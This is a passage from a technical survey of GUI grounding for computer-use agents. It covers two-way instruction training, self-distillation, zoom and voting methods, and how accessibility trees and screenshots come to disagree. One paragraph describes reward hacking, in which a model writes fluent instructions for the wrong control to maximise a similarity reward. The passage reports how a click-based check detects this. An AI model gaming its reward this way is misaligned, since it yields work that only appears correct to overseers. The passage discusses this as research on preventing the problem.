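In the supervised stage, they reverse every example. One version gives the instruction and asks for the location, and the other gives the location and asks for the instruction. This turns 2.24 million examples into 4.48 million without new labels. The reinforcement stage uses about 63,000 examples. For the Save icon, one round would go like this:

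1. The model receives the screenshot and the icon's location and writes four instructions, such as "Click the floppy disk in the toolbar".
2. The program compares each one with the original instruction using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. If the score is below 0.85, the written instruction earns nothing, and the program uses the original in its place for the next step.
3. The model receives each of the four instructions without the location and tries to find the target four times, for a total of 16 clicks.
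4. Each click earns 0.1 for the right type of action and another 0.9 if it also hits the target. An answer in an invalid format loses 0.2.
5. A written instruction earns its BERTScore if at least one of its four clicks hit the target, and otherwise nothing.
6. The program calculates advantages separately for the four instructions and for each set of four clicks, then updates the model on all 20 answers.

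The check in step 5 prevents another form of reward hacking. If similarity were the only reward, the model could write fluent instructions that describe the wrong control, such as the star that follows a repository instead of the one that bookmarks a page. Shi and colleagues labelled 300 written instructions by hand and found 27 that were wrong. The similarity threshold caught 5 of the 27, a language model judge caught 20, and the check by clicking caught 25. The clicking check also rejected 13 of the 273 correct instructions.

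The same model writes the instruction and follows it, so the check isn't independent. The model could in principle settle on wordings that only it can follow, but comparing them with the original instruction makes this less likely.

Shi and colleagues compared training methods on the same base model and data. The second column leaves out UI-Vision, since some of their data came from GroundCUA, which shares applications with that test:

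| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Average of five tests | Without UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 74.8% |
| Supervised, finding targets only | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| Supervised, both directions | 67.6% | 74.5% |
| The same, then distance reward | 69.6% | 76.3% |
| The same, then hit reward | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| The same, then Gaussian reward | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| The same, then two-way method without the check by clicking | 70.1% | 76.4% |
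| The same, then full two-way method | 72.8% | 79.4% |

The shape of the reward mattered less than the two-way method. Scores with the three rewards differ by 1.2 points, and the full method scores 2.0 points above the best of them. Without the check, writing instructions was no better than ordinary training with the hit reward. Supervised training raised the overall average only because of UI-Vision. It slightly lowered the average on the other four tests, so all of the improvement on those tests came from reinforcement learning.

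The two-way method also uses more samples, 20 per target instead of 16. To see whether this explains the gain, Shi and colleagues ran ordinary training with 20 clicks per target. Its average on the four tests other than UI-Vision rose from 77.3% to 77.5%, still below the two-way method's 79.4%.

Another comparison shows where the gain comes from. On the rewritten OSWorld-G instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 67.4%. Adding instructions from a fixed copy of the model raised the score to 68.2%, and adding instructions from the model as it changed during training raised it to 68.8%. Also rewarding the model for its instructions raised the score to 69.5%. Adding only the varied wordings from a fixed copy is much simpler and would give a developer more than a third of the improvement.

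Better grounding also helped agents complete slightly more whole tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner, the agent completed 42.8% of OSWorld tasks using BiGrounder, compared with 40.2% using the base model. The method raised average grounding accuracy by only 1.2 to 1.4 points when it was applied to larger, newer base models and used much less training data.

BiGrounder never declined an infeasible instruction in OSWorld-G. The reinforcement stage probably contributed to this, because it used only examples whose target the model could hit at least once. The model could therefore earn a reward only by clicking, not by declining.

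### Learning from a better-informed copy

Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, so it doesn't show which digit was wrong. Self-distillation gives feedback on every token by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student gets the ordinary screenshot and writes an answer. The teacher gets a version with the target highlighted and most of the rest masked, and produces probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

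The teacher has to continue from what the student has already written, even if that is wrong. Suppose the Save icon extends horizontally from 778 to 784 on a grid from 0 to 1000. If the student has written "7", the teacher can steer it towards 78 and then 781, but if it has written "6", no further digits can lead to the icon, and the teacher's guidance may only make a wrong number look more plausible.

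Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Right Teacher*, therefore check whether the teacher's preferred digit can still lead into the target's box. If it can't, they halve the weight of that digit in training. They also give more weight to digits that the teacher considers more probable. All the methods in this comparison started from Qwen3.5-9B, and the averages cover six tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
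|---|---|
| None | 65.19% |
| Supervised | 68.09% |
| GRPO, best result over a full pass through the data | 68.30% |
| Self-distillation without weighting | 68.91% |
| GUI-SD, an earlier weighting method | 70.07% |
| Self-distillation with both weights | 72.23% |

Neither weight improved the overall result on its own. On a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, self-distillation without weighting raised the average from 64.34% to 66.59%, and the two weights together added only 0.70 points more. Most of the gain on that model came from letting the teacher see the target highlighted.

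### Reasoning before the click

Developers can also train a model to write out its reasoning before it gives a location. This helps language models with mathematics, but the evidence for pointing is mostly negative. Tang and colleagues trained their model both ways with the Gaussian reward. It scored 88.7% on ScreenSpot-v2 when it reasoned first and 93.3% when it answered directly, which also took 16 tokens instead of 130. They suggest that the written reasoning draws the model's attention away from the picture, but they did not test this.

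In *GUI-R1* (2025), which rewarded reasoning and actions together, the model's answers first became shorter during training and then gradually longer. The model never developed the habit, seen in models trained on mathematics, of noticing and correcting its own mistakes. The paper suggests this was because each example was a single picture, so the model had no earlier wrong actions to look back on.

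Yang and colleagues attribute part of the harm to supervised training. The reasoning in their examples averages 210 tokens. If a click takes 15 tokens and every token counts equally, the click makes up only about 7% of what the model learns to reproduce. They therefore give more weight to the tokens for the action and its location, and they mix in examples without reasoning. After this training and then reinforcement learning, their 4-billion-parameter model's completion rate on the phone tasks in AndroidWorld was 15.6 percentage points higher than its base model's. Those tasks require planning as well as pointing, so reasoning can help more there.

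What the model reasons about may matter too. The developers of MAI-UI train it to restate the instruction, for example by describing the control's appearance or function, before giving the coordinates. Shi and colleagues list its 8-billion-parameter version at 65.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to BiGrounder's 66.6%, so this kind of reasoning doesn't rule out accurate clicks. It can help with an instruction such as "make sure I don't lose my changes", where the model has to work out which control to look for. For "click the floppy disk", a direct answer is faster and, judging by Tang and colleagues' evidence, probably more accurate.

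## Finding small targets on large screens

In a shrunken screenshot, a model's prediction may be close to a small control but still miss it by a few pixels. An agent can often correct this without retraining the model by enlarging part of the screen and examining it again. It can also generate several predictions with the model and look for the place where they agree.

### From the crop back to the screen

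Zooming methods work from coarse to fine:

1. The program or the model proposes a region that should contain the target.
2. The program cuts this region out of the original screenshot.
3. It enlarges the crop to a size that the model accepts.
4. The model receives the crop with the instruction and returns a point in it.
5. The program converts the point into a position on the screen and clicks there.

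The agent can repeat the first three steps on smaller and smaller regions. Suppose the crop's top-left corner is at $(x_0, y_0)$ on the screen, and the zoom factor $z$ is the number of pixels in the enlarged crop for each screen pixel. A point $(u, v)$ in the crop then corresponds to

$$x = x_0 + \frac{u}{z}, \qquad y = y_0 + \frac{v}{z}.$$

For example, the model first answers (1008, 43) for the Save icon in the 1280 × 720 picture of the 4K screen. Multiplying by 3 gives (3024, 129) on the screen, 12 pixels to the right of the icon's edge. The program cuts out a region of 640 × 360 pixels around this point. A centred region would extend past the top of the screen, so the program moves it down, and its top-left corner is at (2704, 0). Enlarging the crop to 1280 × 720 makes $z = 2$. The icon is now 48 pixels wide, and the model answers (600, 236):

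$$x = 2704 + \frac{600}{2} = 3004, \qquad y = 0 + \frac{236}{2} = 118.$$

This point is on the icon, whose centre is at (3000, 120). The model's answer was 8 pixels too far right in the crop, which is 4 pixels on the screen. In the shrunken full screenshot, the same 8-pixel error would have been 24 pixels on the screen, enough to miss the icon.

The program has to calculate the zoom factor by comparing the crop with the original screen. The icon looks six times as wide in the crop as in the first picture, but dividing by 6 would put the click at x = 2804, far to the left of the icon. If the program crops repeatedly, it also has to record each crop's position on the original screen, not just its position in the previous crop.

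Enlarging a tiny icon helps partly because the icon otherwise shares an image patch with its surroundings. *GUI-Lens* reports results by target size for eight models on 100 targets from ScreenSpot-Pro. Direct clicks hit 7% of targets less than half a patch across and about 60% of those at least one patch across. Repeated cropping raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points at every target size.

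### Zooming in on the first click

The simplest region to enlarge is the area around the model's first answer. AdaZoom-GUI, by Pei and colleagues, does this only if the target looks small. Its grounder returns a box along with the click, and the program zooms in if the box's shorter side is below one threshold and its longer side is below a second, larger threshold. On ScreenSpot-v2, which has more ordinary screens, zooming in every time lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 91.6%, while zooming in only on small targets gave 94.5%.

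*Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) describes RegionFocus, a method in which the model decides whether to look again at part of the screen. RegionFocus marks the proposed click with a pink star and prompts the same model to check whether the click is correct. If the model rejects the click, it names a new point near the target, and RegionFocus crops regions around that point, each typically half the screen's width and height. The model proposes an action for each region. RegionFocus then marks the proposed points on the screenshot, and the model picks one.

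RegionFocus raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 47.8% to 61.6%, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy only from 26.8% to 32.1%. The smaller model is probably worse at judging its own clicks. On live websites, where the program can also start RegionFocus when a click has no effect, Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 52.7% of tasks with the method and 42.4% without it. With another model, UI-TARS-72B, RegionFocus ran an average of 5.8 times per task.

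### Other ways to choose the region

A model could also draw the crop region itself, but older models do this badly. Luo and colleagues tried it with a 7-billion-parameter model on a subset of the web tasks, and the model scored 28.1%, compared with 43.2% using fixed-size crops around a point.

*GUI-Spotlight* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to choose its own crops of a screenshot. The model can request a quarter of the image by position ("left, top"), a rectangle given by its corners, or the area that best matches a colour. Each crop is added to the conversation, so the model can still refer to the full screenshot. Training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 18,500 examples raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 38.7% to 52.8%. The method requires this training because the original model could barely use the tools over several steps.

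*Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the work between two models and needs no training. A general model scores each cell of a 3 × 3 grid for relevance to the instruction. The program keeps dividing the best cells until they are less than about 600 pixels wide or high. A small grounding model then picks a point within each remaining region, and the general model checks the results. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash alone hits 2.0% of targets and OS-Atlas-4B alone hits 3.7%, but together they hit 35.7%.

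**Search over regions.** DRS-GUI chooses a region before the main model is involved. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DRS-GUI*, use a screen parser to list the elements and a small language model to score how closely each description matches the instruction. The program can then narrow the region around the best matches (Focus), move to another part of the screen (Shift) or widen the region (Scatter). It tries up to eight such moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances following up good options with trying neglected ones. Each region $R$ receives the score

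$$r(R) = 0.4\,r_{\text{rel}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{cov}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{con}},$$

where $r_{\text{rel}}$ is the average relevance of its elements, with less weight on those that a user can't operate. The term $r_{\text{cov}}$ compares the elements' total area with that of the region, and $r_{\text{con}}$ is high when a few elements account for most of the relevance. The main model receives only the best region.

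With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 38.9% to 55.7% for text and from 7.1% to 16.9% for icons. The search depends on the parser's descriptions, which may explain the smaller percentage-point gain for icons.

**Position references.** In GUI-Lens, the model uses a list of text and icon positions to choose a region. It then receives an enlarged crop of that region, with the listed positions that fall inside it, and either crops again or clicks. The list matters mostly for weaker models. Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 14.0 points and GPT-5.5's by only 1.0.

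The main results on ScreenSpot-Pro are:

| Method | Model | Accuracy without and with the method | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaZoom-GUI | Its own 4B grounder | 61.6% → 70.6% | At most one more call |
| RegionFocus | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.8% → 61.6% | One check per click, and several calls after a rejection |
| GUI-Spotlight | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.7% → 52.8% | One call per crop, plus training |
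| Grid search | OS-Atlas-4B with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% → 35.7% | Repeated calls to both models |
| DRS-GUI | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.8% → 40.9% | Parser and region search, but no extra calls to the main model |
| GUI-Lens | GPT-5.5 | 74.8% → 87.9% | Up to eight crops, with checks |

GUI-Lens can achieve most of its gain with less computation. With at most two crops and no checks, GPT-5.5 gained 10.3 points on a sample of 300 targets and took 1.27 times as long as with a direct click. With checks on, raising the limit from two crops to four improved accuracy by only 0.33 points.

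The gains in the table aren't directly comparable because the starting models differ. *GUI-Lens* also compares methods on the same models. Two of them are ZoomClick, which zooms in repeatedly around the predicted click, and UI-Zoomer, which zooms in when the model seems uncertain. These are the scores on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Method | MiniMax-M3.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
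| Direct click | 45.9% | 26.6% | 18.3% |
| AdaZoom-GUI | 62.3% | 27.5% | 52.1% |
| ZoomClick | 69.1% | 58.6% | 38.0% |
| UI-Zoomer | not tested | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| GUI-Lens | 78.9% | 72.9% | 77.5% |

How much a zooming method helps clearly depends on the model. AdaZoom-GUI barely helped DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although in this test it ran without the grounder that Pei and colleagues trained for it. All these comparisons come from the paper that introduced GUI-Lens, a method that can use many more calls than the others. But the extra calls don't explain all of GUI-Lens's advantage. With GPT-5.5, letting the model choose each region was more accurate than zooming in around clicks for the same number of rounds.

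### Agreement between repeated answers

An agent can also sample several answers to the same instruction and look for the area where they overlap. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, do this with 64 sampled boxes. Every pixel gets one vote from each box that contains it:

$$v(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[(x, y) \in R_k],$$

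where $R_k$ is box number $k$, $K$ is the number of boxes, and the bracket counts as 1 if the pixel is inside the box and 0 otherwise. The program finds the pixels with the most votes, takes the largest connected area of them and clicks its centre.

Suppose the model returns four boxes for the Save icon in the 1280 × 720 picture:

- (994, 34) to (1002, 42)
- (998, 37) to (1007, 46)
- (995, 36) to (1004, 45)
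- (1012, 36) to (1020, 44), which is around the Print icon

The first three boxes overlap between 998 and 1002 horizontally and between 37 and 42 vertically. Each pixel in this region has three votes, and the region's centre, (1000, 39.5), is on the Save icon. If the model had returned only the box around the Print icon, the agent would have clicked the wrong control.

Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which returns boxes, from 86.5% to 88.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and from 19.8% to 24.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Models that return points gained much less. For these, Du and colleagues replace each point with a 50 × 50 square, which may be much larger or smaller than the control. UGround-V1-7B did not improve on ScreenSpot-v2, and InternVL3-8B lost 0.8 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro. Gains this small rarely justify generating 64 answers per click, but fewer may be enough because accuracy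 levels off as the number of answers grows.

Agreement may be more useful as a measure of confidence. In the example, three of four boxes overlap, so the agreement is 0.75. A program could click when this value is high and zoom in or ask the user when it is low. UI-Zoomer samples eight boxes and decides whether to zoom in by combining their agreement with the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

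High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. A model that mistakes the Print icon for the Save icon may choose it every time. Du and colleagues note that voting helps with imprecise answers but not when the model doesn't recognise the target. GUI-Actor reports that some models also give nearly identical coordinates in every sample. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold using examples with known answers.

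### Crops that leave out the target or its context

If the first crop leaves out the target, zooming further into that crop cannot find it, just as an agent cannot choose an element that has been filtered out of a list. For eight models, *GUI-Lens* reports how often a window half the screen's width and height, centred on the model's direct click, contained the target. For DeepSeek-V4.1, the window contained the target 78% of the time, although only 22% of the direct clicks hit it. An agent that only zoomed into this window could therefore reach at most 78% accuracy. GUI-Lens reached 80% with the same model because it can choose other regions and start again.

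Methods detect or avoid a bad crop in several ways:

- **Checking each step:** GUI-Lens marks the proposed crop or click on the image and asks the model whether it fits the instruction. A rejection returns the search to the full screen. Without these checks, accuracy fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and by 1.7 for GPT-5.5, a difference small enough to be chance.
- **Keeping several regions:** When Li and colleagues increased the number of grid cells kept at each step from 3 to 9, accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the general model rose from 12.7% to 23.4% on difficult screenshots of development software. More regions also mean more calls.
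- **Moving to another region:** On ScreenSpot-v2, Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of UGround-V1-7B from 87.6% to 89.8% by only narrowing the region, and to 91.8% by also allowing the search to move and widen it.
- **Marking failed attempts:** RegionFocus leaves stars at the points it has already tried so that the model looks elsewhere. This worked better than listing their coordinates as text, with scores of 43.2% and 37.2% on the subset of web tasks.

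A model that checks its own proposed points can repeat its mistakes. In the grid method, the general model checks points that the small grounder proposes. Removing this check lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 27.8%, more than removing any other part that Li and colleagues tested.

A crop can also contain the target but leave out what identifies it. In a table with a Delete button in every row, a tight crop may cut off the file name that shows which row the button belongs to. A check that uses only this crop would also miss a click in the wrong row. GUI-Lens adds an 8% margin on each side of a crop, which helps with nearby labels but not with a column heading far above.

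Loss of context is one likely reason zooming can reduce accuracy on ordinary screens. On OSWorld-G, whose screenshots are smaller than most in ScreenSpot-Pro, ZoomClick was less accurate than a direct click with all three models in the comparison above. GLM-5.3-Flash had the largest drop, from 68.0% to 43.5%. GUI-Lens raised the same model's score to 85.3%.

### Zooming with the strongest models

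Stronger models gain less from zooming, and for some the gain has disappeared. On the sample of 100 ScreenSpot-Pro targets, the results were:

| Model | Largest image sent without shrinking | Direct click | With GUI-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 megapixels | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8 | 6% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.2 | 19% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 1.8 | 22% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M3.1 | 4.1 | 39% | 77% |
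| MiniMax-M3 | 4.2 | 46% | 83% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 30.7 | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 30.7 | 96% | 95% |

The losses for the two GPT-6 models amount to one or two targets and could be due to chance. Both models received every screenshot at full resolution, so cropping added no detail.

Cropping still helped leading models that were slightly older. On the full test, GPT-5.5 gained 13.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7 gained 24.9, from 57.4% to 82.3%. Part of Claude's gain may come from the service used in the experiment, which shrank images to 2,000 pixels on the longer side. A widescreen image of that size has about 2.25 megapixels, well below the model's own limit.

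A developer can estimate the gain before building the full procedure. *GUI-Lens* gives a formula fitted to the eight models:

$$\Delta = 0.31\,(C - D)\,K + (1 - D)\,\big(0.16\,R + 0.17\,(1 - b)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the accuracy of direct clicks, $C$ the share of targets inside the window around the click, and $K$ the share that the model recognises among enlarged candidates. $R$ is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of reasoning tokens per call, and $b$ measures image resolution from 0 to 1. For GLM-5.3-Flash, $D = 0.19$, $C = 0.91$, $K = 0.85$, $R = 1.53$ and $b = 0.56$, which gives a gain of about 45 points, compared with a measured gain of 44. For GPT-6.1-Sol the formula gives about one point. Leaving out each model in turn and predicting its gain from the others gave an average error of 3.3 points, but eight models are a small basis for predictions about new ones.

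With GPT-6.1-Sol, GUI-Lens hit two small targets that direct clicking had missed, but missed three others that direct clicking had hit. In those three cases, the model made its final choice from the enlarged crop without its earlier reasoning and picked a similar element, such as the original file instead of its copy. Giving the model that reasoning corrected one of the three errors but caused a new one.

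One of the two recovered targets was a 23-pixel icon called "Chip planner". The model also hit it in all three attempts when the program enlarged the whole screenshot by 50%, which keeps all the context.

The format of the coordinates can affect accuracy more than zooming does. GPT-6-Luna hit 82% of the targets when it gave coordinates in pixels, but only 3% when it gave them through a tool call. Testing a few formats takes much less compute than adding a search to every click.

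## How the screen and its structural description come to disagree

A screenshot shows what the software has drawn. The structure comes from the software's code and from names that developers write, and the agent's program usually reads it at a slightly different moment. The two can therefore disagree about the same screen, for seven main reasons:

| Cause | Typical wrong action | Sign in the log |
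|---|---|---|
| A control has no name | The agent reports that the control doesn't exist, or picks a named one nearby | An entry with a role and bounds but no name |
| A name contradicts the visible text | The agent operates a control with the right name and the wrong function | The screenshot shows different text inside the entry's bounds |
| An entry has no counterpart on the screen | The agent clicks empty space, or whatever is there instead | The click succeeds but has no effect or an unrelated one |
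| Something covers the control | The click hits the object on top | The entry's bounds lie under a dialog, or the program returns "Element not clickable" |
| A whole region has one blank entry | The agent clicks the middle of the region | Different instructions lead to the same point |
| The bounds use a different coordinate frame | Every click misses in the same way | All clicks are off by the same distance or the same ratio |
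| The page changed after the program read the structure | The agent uses an old value or a control that is gone | The capture times differ, or the program returns "Ref detached from the DOM" |

The two error messages come from Vardanyan's browser agent.

### Missing names

On Android, a control without visible text usually gets its name from a content description, which the app's developer has to write. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how often developers do this in two collections of screens used to train and test agents. Rico, from 2017, has 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, consists of recordings of people carrying out tasks, and the half they analysed has 49,822 screens. Together, the screens contain 17.4 million elements.

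Most of these elements don't need a description, often because they show text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a visible element as needing one if it showed no text and was either an image or something a user can operate. About 2 million elements met this rule, and these are the shares that had a description:

| Type of element | Rico | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
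| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Text elements that show no text | 4.09% | 45.52% |
| Other | 26.63% | 38.91% |
| All elements that need a description | 17.74% | 57.27% |

In both collections, input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches are the least likely to have a name. Some text fields have a hint, the text shown when the field is empty, which a screen reader can use as a name. Counting hints as names raises the share of named input controls in AndroidControl to only 30.99%.

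The true coverage is probably somewhat higher than these figures, because decorative images need no description and the tree doesn't show which images are decorative. But some descriptions are useless. In Rico, 10.25% of them only name the type of control, repeat an internal identifier or consist of a single character or number, compared with 1.95% in AndroidControl. An app's rating doesn't indicate how well its controls are labeled. Coverage in Rico was 19.38% for apps rated below 3.5 and 17.61% for apps rated above 4.5.

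Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn that they compared two datasets rather than two dates, so the gap of 39.5 percentage points between the collections doesn't show how much Android apps improved in seven years. The collections also differ in how their creators chose the apps, how they captured the screens and which versions of Android they used. AndroidControl covers 833 apps chosen for task demonstrations, which are probably better maintained than the broad selection in Rico. A large gap remained under five different counting rules, ranging from 29.6 to 40.2 points.

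They also found that well-labelled controls are overrepresented in people's demonstrations. Among tappable graphics without text, 70.0% of those that people touched had a description, compared with 61.0% of the others on the same screens. About 5.5 percentage points of this difference arose because people visited screens with better-labelled icons, and about 3.5 because they touched better-labelled icons within a screen. Among all elements that need a description, touched elements had one slightly less often than untouched ones (54.1% against 56.9%), but most of the untouched elements are images that can't be tapped.

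A test built from such recordings may therefore be easier than real use for an agent that relies on names. That depends on which controls users ask for, which the recordings can't show. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting success separately for targets with and without a description.

An entry's role can also fail to indicate that a user can tap the element. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows an Android screen whose description lists three tappable navigation icons only as images. A filter that keeps only buttons and links would drop all three.

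### Names that contradict the visible text

A web developer can name an element for screen readers with an attribute called aria-label, and the browser then puts this name in the accessibility tree instead of the visible text. Sighted users never see the name, so a mistake can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a developer copies the code of the dialog's Save button to make the Cancel button and changes only the visible text:

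```
<button aria-label="Save">Cancel</button>
```

In the tree, the dialog now has two buttons named "Save" and none named "Cancel". An agent that picks the second "Save" closes the dialog without saving. The click lands where the program aimed it, so the log looks normal unless it includes the screenshot.

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a crawler on 38 live websites. It collected 55 elements whose aria-label didn't match the visible text, and 105 whose title attribute, which browsers show as a small pop-up when the mouse rests on an element, didn't match. The crawler counted a mismatch only if neither text contained the other. Many of the mismatches are harmless because the two texts describe the same control in different words. The crawl shows that such conflicts exist on ordinary websites, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

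### Entries for elements that are not on the screen

An app may keep a closed menu in its view hierarchy so it can reopen the menu quickly. If the app doesn't mark the menu as hidden, its items look available to an agent. In the example from Bishop and colleagues, one third of the screen's description refers to elements a user can't see.

The largest count of such entries comes from CLAY, a set of corrected labels for Rico. For *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale*, Li, Baechler and colleagues (2022) had 15 people compare the view hierarchies of 59,555 screens with the screenshots. They assigned each element a type, such as button or checkbox, or flagged it as invalid if its box didn't correspond to a valid object in the screenshot. At least one element was invalid on 22,273 screens, or 37.4%. Zhang and colleagues put the share of all elements that were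 invalid at 10.6%, so an affected screen had six or seven invalid elements on average.

Besides elements that are not on the screen, "invalid" also covers greyed-out objects in the background and boxes that only partly match their objects. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 250 elements that CLAY flags as invalid or background, and both judged the element absent in only 114 cases. The 10.6% figure therefore probably overstates how often an agent would find an entry for something that isn't on the screen.

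CLAY's counts leave out some problems in raw view hierarchies. Before labelling, Li and colleagues removed elements that the app marked as invisible, elements completely covered by others, and boxes that were blank or extremely small. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 48.7% of all nodes in Rico have no area, and that the app still marks 1,716 of these as visible. A program that filters the tree should therefore check an element's size as well as its visibility flag. CLAY's counts also leave out the opposite error, objects that appear on the screen but have no entry in the hierarchy. Since Rico dates from 2017, the shares may be different in current apps.

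Li and colleagues trained a model to find invalid elements from the screenshot. It found 82.0% of them, and 83.3% of the elements it flagged were invalid. In a sample of the invalid elements it missed, over half had boxes that were slightly shifted or too loose, a problem that people also find hard to judge.

### Covered controls

The tree shows which element contains which, but it may not show which one is in front. According to Vardanyan, when a page stacks dialogs and overlays, an agent may click elements in the background while a dialog is open.

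In the editor, the toolbar's Save button keeps its entry, e5, while the dialog is open. If the agent chooses e5 and the program clicks at its position, the click hits the layer the dialog puts over the page, and nothing happens. The next reading of the tree still lists e5 as an ordinary button, so the agent may try it again.

The order of entries can also mislead an agent. Developers often make tooltips and help texts appear in front of everything else by placing them at the end of the page's code, without linking them to the controls they explain. The hint "Use letters and numbers only" may appear directly below the file name field on the screen but after the last button in the list.

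### Regions with one blank entry

Some parts of a screen have no structure that the agent's program can read, such as the content that Google Sheets and similar applications draw on a canvas. A remote desktop shows another computer's screen, but the accessibility tree stays on that computer. The contents of a web page embedded in a phone app can also be missing from the app's tree.

Suppose the text editor runs on a remote computer. The local tree has a single entry for the whole picture, with its left edge at 0, its top at 40, a width of 1920 and a height of 1040. Its centre is at (0 + 960, 40 + 520) = (960, 560). A program that clicks the centre of the chosen entry would click there whether the instruction was "click Save", "click Cancel" or "open the File menu".

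*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026), which describes a set of tools for operating macOS applications, shows how much such gaps matter. Without these tools, OpenAI's agent Codex completed 45.2% of the tasks in which the important controls had useful accessibility information, and 27.8% of the tasks in which this information was missing, incomplete or unreliable at critical steps. The two groups contained different tasks, so other difficulties may account for part of the difference.

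### Bounds in a different coordinate frame

An entry can describe the right control but give a position that doesn't match the screenshot. This can happen because of display scaling or because the positions are measured from different starting points. A browser measures an element's position from the top-left corner of the area where it shows the page, while the operating system measures from the corner of the screen.

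Suppose the bounds of the dialog's Save button come from the browser and are centred at (956, 620), and the browser's tabs and address bar take up the top 90 pixels of the screen. A program that clicks through the browser can use those coordinates, but one that moves the mouse through the operating system has to add 90 pixels to the vertical coordinate and click at (956, 710). If it doesn't, the click lands 90 pixels too high, perhaps in the file name field.

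Scrolling can cause the same kind of error. If a program measures positions from the top of the whole page, its clicks are correct until the page scrolls, then off by the scrolled distance. This offset is the same for every click, unlike a scaling error, so a few test clicks in different places can distinguish the two. The TACTILE tools avoid both errors by converting all positions to one coordinate frame before the model receives them.

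### Structure from an earlier moment

A page can change between the time a program reads its structure and the time it takes a screenshot. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this on live websites. Their crawler saved the DOM, waited for a fixed time, took a screenshot and looked for text that had changed. It found 65 cases, mostly clocks, counters and tickers such as those for share prices. The DOM and the screenshot were each correct when captured, but models often repeat the outdated value from the DOM even when they can read the new one in the screenshot.

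Even if the screenshot and the structural description are captured at the same time, the screen can change while the model works. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* compares this to a type of software error called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks a condition, such as whether a user may open a file, and acts on the result after the condition has changed. For an agent, the check is the model's reading of the screenshot and the use is the mouse click. An agent usually can't lock the screen between the two steps the way an operating system can lock a file.

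### A dialog that closes before the click

Suppose the Save dialog is open. The program reads the accessibility tree at 0 seconds, takes a screenshot at 0.2 seconds and starts to click at 6.7 seconds. This delay is realistic, since Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. While the model is working, the user changes their mind and presses Escape, which closes the dialog:

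| The dialog closes at | Tree | Screenshot | Screen at the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Dialog open | Dialog closed | Dialog closed |
| 3 seconds | Dialog open | Dialog open | Dialog closed |

In the first case, the program could discover the problem by comparing the tree with the screenshot. In the second, the tree and screenshot match but are both out of date, so only another look at the screen would help.

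The consequences depend on how the agent acts. Suppose it has already planned to click the file name field, type "report" and click Save. If it uses coordinates, the first click places the cursor in the document behind the dialog. "report" then goes into the user's text, and the last click only moves the cursor. All three actions succeed, so the log contains no error.

If the agent uses identifiers, the program looks for the file name field, e14. In an editor that removes the dialog from the page when it closes, this search would cause an error, and the program would stop before doing any harm. But some editors only hide the dialog, so e14 and the Save button, e15, still exist. Native commands could then fill in the hidden field and save the document after the user had cancelled.

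Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four moments in such a sequence: the screen changes, the agent receives an observation, its decision becomes final, and the application receives the action. The order of these moments determines what kind of failure results:

| Failure | Example with the dialog |
|---|---|
| Missed | A warning appears in the dialog and disappears again between two screenshots |
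| Stale | A new screenshot shows that the dialog has closed, but the agent decides from the old one |
| Invalidated | The dialog closes after the decision is final and before the click arrives |
| Late | The dialog closes by itself after 5 seconds, and the click arrives after 6.7 |

A faster model helps with late actions, but missed warnings require more frequent observation. To avoid stale decisions, the program has to pass along the observation it already has.

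Chen and Wang tested Qwen3.8-27B on a page where a banner appears after two seconds and pushes the Continue button down. When the click went to the button's original position, it missed in all 100 trials. When the program updated the position just before clicking, the click hit in all 100, although the model had not made a new decision. An agent that selects by identifier can get the same benefit if its program looks up the button's position when it clicks instead of using the bounds in the old list.

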